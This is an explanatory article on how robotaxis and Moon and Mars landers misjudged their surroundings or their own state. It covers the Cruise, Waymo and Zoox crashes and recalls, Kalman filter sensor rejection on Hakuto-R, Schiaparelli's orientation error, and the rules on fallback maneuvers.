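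### A bus whose front had disappeared from view

On March 23, 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph. The bus was articulated, with a flexible joint connecting its front and rear sections. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car's sensors detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop. As the bus moved into the lane ahead, the rear section hid the front one. The software kept estimating where the hidden front was going and forecast that the rear would follow it. Within a few seconds the bus slowed, but the software continued to forecast that it would move forward, and the car braked too late.

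The evidence against the forecast was directly ahead of the car. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the car reacted to what the front section of the bus was predicted to do, not to what the rear section was actually doing. It calls the bus's behavior "reasonable and predictable".

Comparing the forecast with measurements would have revealed the error quickly. If a bus traveling at 5 m/s brakes at 1.5 m/s², its rear is 0.75 m behind its forecast constant-speed position after one second and 3 m behind after two. A lidar can easily measure such gaps. The forecast was also physically impossible, because the two sections of the bus are joined and the rear can't slow to a stop while the front drives on.

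In Tempe, Uber's software discarded useful history. Cruise's software made the opposite mistake of giving an old observation more weight than a new one. A robot should generally keep track of objects that have gone out of sight, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van, but it has to revise its estimate when visible evidence contradicts it.

The car could have avoided the crash by braking until very late. Assuming the bus had stopped and the car was braking at 6 m/s², the car needed only another 1.7 m to avoid contact. At an initial speed of 20 mph, braking a fifth of a second sooner would have provided that distance.

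### Two collisions with the same pickup

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along a shared center turn lane. The pickup trailed at an angle and stuck out into the travel lane to the right. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a Waymo robotaxi approached from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup.

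Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes both collisions to a wrong forecast of the pickup's motion, which arose because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. Waymo doesn't say what the software predicted. Towed vehicles usually swing back into line behind the vehicle pulling them, so the software may have predicted that the pickup would do so and clear the lane.

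If that is right, evidence against the forecast accumulated for as long as the robotaxi followed the pickup, but it would have been easy to miss in any single measurement. Suppose the software predicts that the pickup will move sideways at 1 m/s, but it doesn't. If the software checks ten times a second, each check finds the pickup only 10 cm from its predicted place, which could pass for sensor noise. But the error is always on the same side, and independent noise would put ten errors in a row on one side only about once in 500 times. A monitor that adds up errors over a second or two can therefore detect a bad forecast that a monitor examining one measurement at a time would miss.

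Both collisions happened at low relative speed, so slowing slightly would probably have prevented them until shortly before contact.

Information about the first collision could also have helped the second robotaxi, but Waymo describes no mechanism for passing it on. Engineers could hardly have diagnosed the fault in a few minutes. However, software could have warned other robotaxis on that road to keep away from the tow truck. Every car in such a fleet runs the same predictor, so if one car forecasts a situation wrongly, the next is likely to make the same mistake.

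### An emergency stop in the wrong place

The earliest of these crashes happened on June 3, 2022, when a driverless Cruise car was making an unprotected left turn (across oncoming traffic without a green arrow). Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) describes an oncoming car going about 40 mph, in a 25 mph zone, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise's software predicted that this car would turn right, into the road that the Cruise car was entering. An emergency feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The oncoming car then left the right-turn lane, went straight and hit the right rear of the Cruise car.

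The oncoming car's lane was good evidence that it would turn right, and Cruise cites it, but the car's speed was evidence against the forecast. A car that keeps its sideways acceleration to 4 m/s² can take a right turn with a 10 m radius at up to about 14 mph. Slowing to that from 40 mph takes two seconds and 23 m of firm braking, so a car still going 40 mph within 23 m of the turn was unlikely to take it. The filing doesn't give the car's distance when the reflexive planner acted, so this evidence may have come too late.

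Cruise's software acted on its forecast and braked as a fallback, which left the robotaxi stopped in the path of a car that went straight. Uber's software lost time by delaying its emergency braking. Whether to brake at once or wait for more evidence depends on how reliable the forecast is, so no fixed rule is right in both crashes.

The robotaxi probably had a safe alternative, because Cruise determined that its updated software would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision. The police report put most of the fault on the other driver.

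### Were the other predictors overconfident?

Cruise and Waymo described the predictions as inaccurate or incorrect, but did not say they were confident. None of the four filings gives a probability or explains the repair in any detail. Cruise's 2022 filing mentions only improved "predictive performance". Any overconfidence in those three cases has to be inferred from how the cars behaved.

The evidence that the predictor was overconfident is fairly strong for the bus and pickup crashes, because driving on toward a large vehicle makes sense only if the planner assigns a collision a very low probability. But the predictor may have reported high uncertainty that the planner didn't use, in which case the fault was in the planner.

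The left turn is different because a planner can reasonably brake on a forecast that is probably wrong. If a head-on collision is ten times as bad as an unnecessary stop, braking is the better choice whenever the probability of a collision exceeds 10%. This fits Cruise's argument that its software chose the option with the least potential for a serious crash. The mistake may then have been to underestimate the danger of stopping in the middle of a junction. The evidence is not enough to call this crash a case of overconfidence.

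### The companies' case

The companies make three points in their defense: such events are rare, the damage was small, and they can repair a whole fleet quickly.

Cruise counted one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. One crash is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The standard 95% interval for a count of one runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the true rate could be anywhere from one in 22,000 turns to one in almost five million. Cruise also did not report how many of those turns involved a speeding car in the right-turn lane. If only a handful did, the software may have been quite likely to fail in that situation. The bus crash was also the only one of its kind in over a million driverless miles, and Cruise's cars met such buses every day.

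Zoox, Waymo and Cruise (for the bus crash) reported no injuries. The 2022 filing has no information on injuries. Low severity is a weaker argument than rarity, because severity depends on speed and on what the car hits. The Zoox fault appeared only on faster roads, and in October 2023 another Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

The speed of repair varied:

| Crash | Vehicles recalled | Days until the whole fleet had the update | Days until the recall filing |
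|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, left turn, June 2022 | 80 | 33 | 84 |
| Cruise, bus, March 2023 | 300 | 2 | 11 |
| Waymo, towed pickup, December 2023 | 444 | 32 | 67 |
| Zoox, driveway, April 2025 | 270 | 9 | 23 |

Two of the fleets were fixed within days, and two took about a month. During that month, Cruise disabled unprotected left turns, while Waymo kept its service running. Even a month is fast compared with how human drivers improve, because they can't all learn from one person's crash.

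The companies' best argument, at least for Waymo, is the overall crash record. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, compared 127 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same places at the same times. Waymo's rate was 82% lower for crashes with any injury (95% interval 77% to 88%), 86% lower for crashes that set off an airbag, and 90% lower for crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Waymo (2026) estimates that this amounts to 359 fewer injury crashes.

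Waymo's cars drive proportionally more at night, when human crash rates are highest, and matching the human benchmark to them by place and time raises it by 41% to 71%. Without this adjustment, the injury reduction would be smaller but still around 70% or 75%. Waymo did this research itself, though it passed peer review at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* (Awan 2026, *Waymo research*).

A preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside group, reached a similar conclusion. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 by hand and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of rear-ending another vehicle was 91% lower. Waymo's cars, at least, therefore rarely cause crashes like Cruise's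 collision with the bus.

Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot calculate crash rates for Zoox or Cruise, which account for three of the four cases here.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares types of crashes instead of crash rates because the mileage data are missing. Among the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars from all operators combined hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. Human drivers hit other vehicles as often as they are hit. Without the dominant operator, the figure for driverless cars is 14 per 100, but the interval runs from 0 to 45.

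In Jang's study, a language model sorted the crashes using the operators' written descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the robotaxi had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of these from the text. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end result. This gap is a reason to read the companies' accounts with care, including the recall filings, which they also write.

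### What an average crash rate leaves out

Robotaxi software can have a low average crash rate and still fail every time in a particular rare situation. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. That is roughly 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers over the same distance. If a situation occurred once in 10 million miles and always ended in an injury crash, it would add 27 crashes and lower the reduction from 82% to 80%. Someone looking only at the average would hardly notice the change.

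The average also covers only certain roads and outcomes. Waymo's benchmarks exclude freeways, where the incidents behind its June 2026 recall of 3,871 vehicles took place. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six robotaxis in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in April, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had operational safeguards in place. On May 18, seven more robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for ongoing construction. The company attributes this to software that failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

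These 13 events show that a shared weakness can affect many cars on the same day, and that a repair prompted by one version of a problem can fail to fix the next. They were not necessarily errors in forecasting other vehicles. The filing lists no collisions, so the events would not add to a crash rate, even one that included freeways.

Waymo had updated every driverless vehicle by June 29. The filing describes this repair in more detail than the earlier ones. As part of the repair, the cars now slow down when the software detects that they may be in a construction zone, rather than only when the detection is certain.

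## The Hakuto-R Moon lander that rejected a correct altitude reading

A robot can also be wrong about its own state. Hakuto-R Mission 1 was an uncrewed Moon lander owned by the Tokyo company ispace. On April 26, 2023 (Japan time), it slowed almost to a standstill about 5 km above the surface because its software calculated that it had reached the ground. It ran its engine until the fuel was gone, and then it fell. Its laser rangefinder was measuring the altitude correctly, but the software had rejected the readings.

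### The descent

ispace (2023) published its analysis a month after the crash. Together with a press briefing that SpaceNews reported, it gives this sequence:

1. At 12:40 a.m. the lander began its descent from an altitude of about 100 km.
2. The software calculated altitude from an inertial measurement unit, which senses the lander's own acceleration and rotation. The rangefinder measured the distance to the ground with a laser. The two figures converged.
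3. The lander crossed the rim of Atlas, a crater more than 50 miles wide. The ground beneath it dropped by about 3 km, so the measured altitude rose by 3 km.
4. The software attributed the gap to a faulty sensor and blocked the rangefinder's altitude data from then on.
5. At about 1:43 a.m., the scheduled landing time, the lander was upright and sinking at less than 1 m/s, as planned. Its calculated altitude was zero and its real altitude was about 5 km.
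6. It kept sinking at about 1 m/s until it ran out of propellant, then hit the surface at more than 100 m/s.

At 1 m/s, the last 5 km would have taken 83 minutes, longer than the whole descent up to that point.

The rim accounts for 3 km of the final 5 km error, and ispace's analysis doesn't explain the rest. The inertial calculation may have drifted once altitude readings were no longer correcting it, or the ground may have kept dropping beyond the rim.

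### How the software weighs a prediction against a measurement

ispace has not published its filter, but the usual method is a Kalman filter, which NASA has used since the Apollo missions. A filter of this kind keeps an estimate of the lander's state and a standard deviation that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. For altitude alone, each cycle has four steps:

1. Predict the new altitude from the last estimate and the measured acceleration. Call the prediction's standard deviation σ_p.
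2. Take a sensor reading, whose standard deviation is σ_s, and subtract the prediction from it. The result is the gap.
3. Divide the gap by the standard deviation expected for it, √(σ_p² + σ_s²). If the result is above a threshold, such as 3, reject the reading.
4. Otherwise, move the estimate toward the reading by the fraction σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_s²) of the gap.

Suppose, for illustration, that the prediction is uncertain by 50 m and the sensor by 10 m. The expected standard deviation of the gap between prediction and reading is √(2,500 + 100), or about 51 m. A jump of 3,000 m is then 59 standard deviations, so the filter rejects the reading. If the prediction were instead uncertain by 1,500 m, the same jump from the same sensor would be 2 standard deviations, so the filter would accept the reading and raise its estimate by almost the full 3,000 m.

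The rejection test in step 3 is standard practice. Without it, a single reading wrong by 3,000 m would shift the estimate in the 50 m example by 2,885 m. Carpenter and D'Souza (2025), in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a handbook for NASA engineers, call such a test essential for the type of Kalman filter that spacecraft generally use, because its equations are approximations that become inaccurate when a gap is large.

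### Why an overconfident estimate shuts out corrections

The test relies on the filter's own estimate of its uncertainty. In the standard equations, each accepted reading reduces that estimate by an amount that depends only on σ_p and σ_s. The estimated uncertainty therefore shrinks at the same rate whether the accepted readings fit the filter's predictions well or badly.

In the example, one accepted reading cuts the uncertainty from 50 m to 9.8 m, and a hundred cut it to 1 m if no uncertainty is added between them. After those hundred readings, the largest gap that passes the test has fallen from 153 m to 30 m. Real filters add some uncertainty at each prediction to prevent this, and the designers have to choose how much. Carpenter and D'Souza write that if the reported uncertainty falls faster than the real error, the filter starts to ignore new measurements even when the gap is large.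 They recommend underweighting, which makes the filter respond less to very precise readings while its estimate is still poor, so that its reported uncertainty falls more slowly.

Rejecting a correct reading leaves the error in the estimate, so the next correct reading shows much the same gap. The filter can recover only if its uncertainty grows enough for the gap to pass the test. With a threshold of 3, a 3,000 m gap passes once the uncertainty reaches 1,000 m. If the uncertainty starts at 50 m and grows by 1 m per second, that takes almost 16 minutes. If the software has permanently disabled the sensor, the filter never accepts another reading from it. ispace's description is consistent with both software that keeps testing the readings and software that disables the sensor.

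NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) recommends two commands to get out of this state. One overrides the rejection test, and the other resets the filter's uncertainty without changing its estimate. In the example, resetting the uncertainty to 1,500 m would make the filter accept the next reading. Operators could have sent Hakuto-R such a command if the lander supported one and they had recognized the problem. The spacecraft stayed in radio contact until it crashed, and a signal takes only about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon. ispace's analysis doesn't mention either command.

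Unlike Uber's software in Tempe, the lander's software did use its prediction error, but it attributed the error to the sensor when the prediction was wrong.

### A sensible rule at the wrong landing site

Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, told reporters that the filter was there "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure." For example, a broken rangefinder that read 3 km too high could make a lander brake far too late.

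Whether a 3 km jump in the altitude reading suggests a broken sensor depends on the ground below. Suppose a sensor fault causes such a jump in one landing in 1,000. Over a flat plain, where the ground almost never drops by 3 km, a fault is by far the more likely explanation. On a route that crosses the rim of Atlas, the ground is certain to drop that far, so the jump is about 1,000 times as likely to come from a correct sensor as from a faulty one.

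ispace had originally planned to land on a plain, Lacus Somniorum. It changed the site after the mission's critical design review in February 2021, to get more benefit from the mission for itself and its payload customers. According to Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, the company settled on Atlas only about a month before the launch in December 2022, after extensive testing for the earlier site. ispace concluded that its landing simulations had not adequately included the terrain along the new route. The American engineering company Draper wrote the software, but ispace accepted the blame because Draper had worked to its requirements.

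The comparison also left out the terrain in a more basic way. An inertial unit senses only the lander's motion, while a rangefinder measures the lander's distance from the ground. To compare them, software has to assume a height for the ground, and the expected gap between the two readings should include any uncertainty about that height. Adding 1,500 m of terrain uncertainty would have let the correct reading through, but it would also have let through a broken sensor's error of 4 km, which is less than three times 1,500 m. A map of the ground along the route is a better remedy because the predicted reading then jumps at the rim too, and the test can stay strict everywhere else.

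### Schiaparelli, which kept its altimeter and still crashed

Making software eventually accept an altimeter it has rejected can correct a wrong rejection, but it doesn't guarantee a safe landing. A European Space Agency (ESA) Mars lander had this rule and crashed on October 19, 2016.

*ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the official inquiry report, traces the crash of the test lander Schiaparelli to the moment its parachute opened. The capsule swung so fast that its rotation exceeded the range of its inertial unit, which raised a warning flag. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the capsule was turning steadily at the highest rate the unit could measure, when it was actually swinging back and forth. By the time the flag cleared, the calculated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, or nearly upside down.

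The engineers believed the flag would stay set for 15 milliseconds, but nobody checked this when the unit was delivered. At 150 degrees per second, a rate their own simulations had exceeded, 15 milliseconds adds about 2 degrees of error, while an error of 165 degrees takes more than a second to build up.

The swinging died down, and about a minute after the parachute opened, the radar altimeter came on and worked correctly. It measured the distance to the ground along the capsule's axis, and the software converted this to altitude by multiplying it by the cosine of the angle between the axis and the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so the software calculated that the lander was deep underground. A distance of 4 km, for example, would become an altitude of −3.9 km.

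A consistency check between the radar and the inertial unit failed for more than five seconds. The software then used the radar data because its designers had reasoned that landing without radar was impossible. It did not check whether its orientation estimate was wrong. The estimated altitude was negative, which met the conditions for the final landing steps, so the software released the parachute and fired the thrusters for 3 seconds. They should have run for about 30 seconds, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at roughly 150 m/s.

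In both landers, the altimeter was right, but the software treated it as the only possible source of error. Hakuto-R's software rejected the correct reading, while Schiaparelli's combined it with a wrong orientation. Forcing the software to use the altimeter reading would probably have helped Hakuto-R, but it can't be a general rule.

### Telling a bad sensor from a bad prediction

To decide whether the sensor or the prediction is at fault, software needs evidence beyond the gap itself. Tolker-Nielsen recommends several plausibility checks for future landers. Three of them give quite different results when applied to Hakuto-R:

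| Check | Schiaparelli | Hakuto-R |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude can't be negative | Detects the error at once | Detects nothing at the rim, but could detect the error after the calculated landing |
| Altitude can't change by kilometers in a second | Detects the error | Could wrongly condemn the rangefinder at the rim |
| Altitude should follow the pre-flight timeline | Detects the error, since the calculated altitude is below ground more than a minute early | Detects nothing, since the wrong estimate reaches zero on schedule |

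A plausibility check is limited by what its designers think is possible. The second check is close to the rule Hakuto-R's software already had. A spacecraft can't climb 3 km in a moment, but its height above the ground can increase that quickly when it flies over a steep drop. The third check fails because the timeline and the estimate shared the same mistaken assumption about the terrain.

A robot can also learn something from how long the disagreement lasts. A stray reflection might spoil one reading, but the gap at Atlas persisted. A broken sensor can produce a persistent gap too, so it also helps to check how the readings change. If a lander is descending at 40 m/s over level ground, a working rangefinder should read 400 m less after ten seconds, even if it disagrees with the predicted altitude by 3 km. A sensor stuck on one value would fail this check, and a failing sensor would probably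 give scattered readings, but a sensor with a constant offset would still pass.

A second, independent sensor gives the strongest evidence. If a radar altimeter had also shown a 3 km rise at the rim, a sensor fault could explain it only if two different instruments had failed in the same way at the same time. If each failed in one landing in 1,000, and their failures were independent, both would fail in one landing in a million. The published accounts of Hakuto-R mention only one instrument that measured altitude. Schiaparelli had partly redundant data that its software didn't use. Its radar was receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if the capsule had really been nearly upside down. The inquiry thought the software could even have used the radar to work out the capsule's orientation, and that the capsule might still have landed.

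When the evidence remains unclear, software can keep two estimates, one with the suspect sensor and one without, and choose an action that is acceptable whichever is right. For Hakuto-R, this would have meant slowing down early in case the lower altitude was right, which is in effect what the lander did. But hovering burns fuel, so it is safe only for a limited time, and the software needs a way to drop the lower estimate once it proves wrong.

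The lander had such proof at 1:43 a.m., when its calculated altitude was zero but it was still sinking and had touched nothing. If it had continued the calculation for another minute at 1 m/s, the result would have been 60 m underground. It may still have had time to land safely. If its engine could produce twice the thrust needed to hover, the lander could have fallen freely for 2.5 km from a standstill at 5 km, reaching 90 m/s, and then braked over the remaining 2.5 km. This would have taken about as much fuel as 111 seconds of hovering. ispace's analysis doesn't give the engine's thrust or the fuel left at 1:43 a.m., so it is unclear whether the lander could have done this. Switching back to the rangefinder at the rim would have left far more margin.

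### The second landing, and the sensor that did fail

After the first crash, ispace revised the software and widened its landing simulations. Its second lander, Resilience, crashed on June 6, 2025, this time because the rangefinder gave valid readings too late for the lander to slow down (ispace, 2025). The first correct readings came at around a kilometer above the surface, according to Mehta's newsletter, Moon Monday. ispace ruled out the guidance software, the propulsion system and a wrongly mounted sensor, and concluded that the rangefinder had probably deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected. Mehta also reports that the supplier had discontinued the first lander's rangefinder, so Resilience carried a different model.

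Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* reports that the last data from Resilience showed it 193 m up and moving at 42 m/s. If all of that speed was downward, stopping in time would have required almost four times the thrust needed to hover.

Two years later, the second lander had the kind of hardware failure that the first lander's filter was meant to survive. No rejection rule could have helped much, because the lander would still have lacked a good altitude reading. Company officials said that the software fixes from the first mission had worked, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025). But the flight was a weak test of whether the software would now accept a correct reading after a large change in terrain, because there were no valid readings until the last kilometer or so.

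ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026) lists seven recommendations from an outside task force that reviewed the second failure. They include more testing, better fault detection and recovery, and terrain-relative navigation, in which software works out the lander's position by comparing images of the ground with stored maps. ispace plans to install such a system, which could provide both an independent position and the height of the ground below.

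Terrain-relative navigation can make a lander's Kalman filter overconfident in another way. The filter normally assumes that the errors in successive readings are independent, but Carpenter and D'Souza warn in their handbook that image-processing systems often deliver positions whose errors persist from one reading to the next. If a hundred such positions share the same 200 m error, averaging them doesn't reduce it, but the filter's stated uncertainty shrinks as if it did. Its rejection test may then exclude correct altimeter readings again. Engineers can guard against this by having the filter estimate the persistent error as a separate quantity.

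ispace's next lander, ULTRA, passed its preliminary design review in November 2026, and the company plans to launch it in 2028, as sorae's *ispace、月着陸船「ULTRA」の基本設計審査を完了 エンジン変更を反映し次の開発段階へ* (2026) reports.

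## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian while pulling over

The Hakuto-R and Schiaparelli landers misjudged where they were. A robot can also misjudge what has just happened to it and then choose the wrong fallback. On October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its path. The Cruise car braked to a stop with her underneath, recorded the crash as a side collision, and began to pull over 0.05 seconds later, dragging her about 6 m (20 feet). She survived with severe injuries.

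The most detailed account is a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise hired Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and published the analysis together with Quinn Emanuel's review (Cruise, 2024). Stanford CIS (2024) cautions that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. The redactions remove much of the passage on how the software chose its response to a collision.

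### From the crosswalk to the final stop

The robotaxi was waiting at a red light in the curb lane, beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, the pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

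| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk; the software has been tracking her for 30 seconds | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 m ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
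| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins | Pulling over |
| 5.8 | A fault monitor orders a stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops with a rear tire on her legs | 0 |

The robotaxi sped up while the pedestrian was crossing in front of it because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was right, but *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) argues that accelerating because of high confidence about a pedestrian's intentions is risky, since it leaves less time to react to a surprise. California law also requires drivers to slow down when they approach someone in a crosswalk.

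The software was also tracking the Nissan, and by 4.8 seconds before impact its forecasts for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision. But it checked those forecasts only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path and did not check whether the Nissan might hit her.

Exponent concludes that the robotaxi might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. This is hard to reconcile with the recorded speeds. When the Nissan struck her, the robotaxi was about 23 m short of the place where it later hit her, and braking firmly at 6 m/s² from 17.6 mph takes about 5 m. A human driver might still have hit her, because people typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. Exponent also calculates that the robotaxi would have just avoided her if it had commanded braking when she landed in the lane, but the actual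 command came half a second later.

### How the software chose to pull over

When Cruise's collision software detected a contact, it estimated what the car had hit and on which side, rated the severity, and chose a response. The responses included an emergency stop, after which the car stayed where it was, and an "outermost lane stop", in which it kept driving until it found an acceptable place at the edge of the road.

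The software located an impact by looking up the tracks of nearby objects from just before it. Just before this impact, the car's own body blocked the lidar's view of nearly all of the pedestrian. Only a raised leg, bent toward the next lane, was visible. The resulting track put her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact, which triggered the milder response of pulling over.

A map error also contributed to the car moving. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, which met the location requirement for the maneuver, but the software's map mislabeled the edge of that lane. The software therefore rejected the spot and drove on to find another. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed put despite the wrong diagnosis.

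The software's failure to recognize her as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage, because it treated anything other than a motor vehicle or other large object as a person outside a vehicle. In effect, it handled the collision as one with a person, and its rules still allowed the car to move.

The Cruise car's error was a wrong diagnosis of a past event, unlike the bad forecasts behind the other robotaxi crashes. A robot can check a forecast against its next sensor readings, but it can check a diagnosis only if engineers have worked out what else would have to be true and written software to check it. For example, if this had been a side collision, the space in front of the bumper would have been empty just before impact, and the wheels would have rolled freely when the car moved off.

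The car had evidence against both, and more besides:

| Evidence | Seconds from impact | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian tracked for 36 seconds disappears a few meters away | From −2.0 | The software stopped tracking her, apart from intermittent detections until −0.3 |
| Something occupies the space directly ahead | −0.41 | The car braked for it, then recorded a side impact |
| The anti-lock brakes act as a wheel runs over her | 0.23 | No effect on the diagnosis |
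| Her lower legs are in view of the left camera | 0 to 8.8 | The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them |
| The left front wheel spins | 3.8 | Traction control recorded it |
| The left rear wheel's rotation doesn't match the others | 5.8 | The fault monitor stopped the car |

The first four were available before the car moved off. The second is the strongest evidence, because the software had just acted on it. The anti-lock event is weak evidence on its own, since hard braking can also cause one.

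The car stopped only because a monitor for mechanical faults misclassified the wheel mismatch as one. Otherwise, the maneuver could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m). Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The car behaved as its designers had specified, but it was acting on incorrect information about the collision.

The last of the three questions asked about every case has an unusually clear answer here. The Cruise robotaxi had already stopped, and the safe action was to stay where it was, whereas the Uber car in Tempe and the Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas ran out of room to stop.

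### Minimal risk condition

A minimal risk condition is the state that an automated vehicle should reach when it can't complete its trip. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a European glossary, defines it as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". This definition requires less than the word "minimal" implies. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* gives two versions of the British standards body's definition. The first required a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". Five months later, BSI changed this to a stopped condition that reduces the risk.

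Its examples of reasons to abandon a trip are a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system, leaving the conditions the system was designed for, and a human driver who doesn't respond to a request to take over. A person is unlikely to be lying next to the wheels in any of these cases.

In those situations, pulling over is often better than stopping in a lane, where drivers don't expect a stationary car. If the driver behind takes 3 seconds to react at night and then brakes at 6 m/s², they need 44 m to stop from 25 mph and 158 m from 65 mph. A car stopped in a lane can also hold up ambulances and fire engines. But pulling over takes longer and depends on more parts of the system working, since the car must steer, find a free space and notice anyone in the way.

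Cruise handled this trade-off with five levels of "degraded state", based on which parts of the car had failed. At level 3, the car could still pull over. At level 4, it slowed gradually while steering out of high-risk places such as junctions. At level 5, having lost its main driving system, it stopped quickly in its lane. The scheme was sensible, but it only accounted for malfunctions, so a car counted as fit to drive if its sensors all worked, even if it had misinterpreted the last two seconds.

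### What the rules ask of a fallback

The broadest new rules are in a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving systems, No. 185. The UN's forum for vehicle rules voted for it on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In a notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement six months to object. Legally, the regulation is adopted and enters into force unless more than a fifth of them object, so the June vote was not the adoption that news reports called it. In early December 2026, the countries still had almost two months to object.

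The regulation uses the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". It specifies when a vehicle must reach one, but not how or where, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarizes proposed guidance. Under that guidance, the vehicle should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on. It could stop in the lane or on the shoulder, or leave the highway and drive to the nearest parking spot. Both of Cruise's options would therefore qualify, leaving the manufacturer to choose between them. The UN working group expects to put the guidance forward for possible adoption in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)).

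A parallel UN regulation, the draft Global Technical Regulation, sets a stricter, more general requirement under a separate agreement that includes the United States. An automated system must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Exponent found that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise's maneuver therefore fails that standard, whichever end state the car was meant to reach.

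Manufacturers must run audited safety management systems and continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, according to UN News (2026). This monitoring can reveal a bad fallback afterwards but can't interrupt it. In April 2026 the engineering body SAE pointed out that the draft didn't require a report when a vehicle reached its stopped state in an unsafe place, or came into conflict with others on the way there (GlobalAutoRegs 2026).

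The international standard *ISO 23793-1:2024* (iTeh Standards, 2024) sorts fallback maneuvers into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the shoulder, and gives principles for choosing between them. It does not cover the detection methods that trigger a maneuver, and Cruise's error was in detection.

### Cruise's recall

Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road for more than three weeks after the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on October 24 and accused the company of not disclosing the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to show officials the full video over poor internet connections and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet on October 26 and filed a recall of 950 driving systems on November 2.

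In the filing, Cruise described the defect as a tendency to pull over when the car should stay still, which could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. The company, whose cars had driven about five million miles in all, estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet covering the 271 million driverless miles that Waymo had reported by June 2026 would have about 3 to 27 such collisions.

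Cruise updated the collision software and said that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on October 2. The filing doesn't explain how the update works. Cruise may have improved the estimate of where an impact occurred, which would help mainly when a body is hidden from the lidar in a similar way. Or it may have barred the car from moving after any contact with a possible pedestrian, which would be the better repair because it works even when the estimate is wrong. The filing doesn't mention the map error.

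### The Zoox robotaxi and the fallen scooter rider

On May 8, 2025, also in San Francisco, someone on an e-scooter ran into an empty, stationary Zoox robotaxi and fell right beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the original collision.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) attributes this to the software, which at speeds below 0.5 m/s could stop detecting a person lying at certain places next to the vehicle. The robotaxi could then drive off. Zoox stopped its driverless vehicles after the incident, updated all 270 affected vehicles by May 21 and filed the recall the next day.

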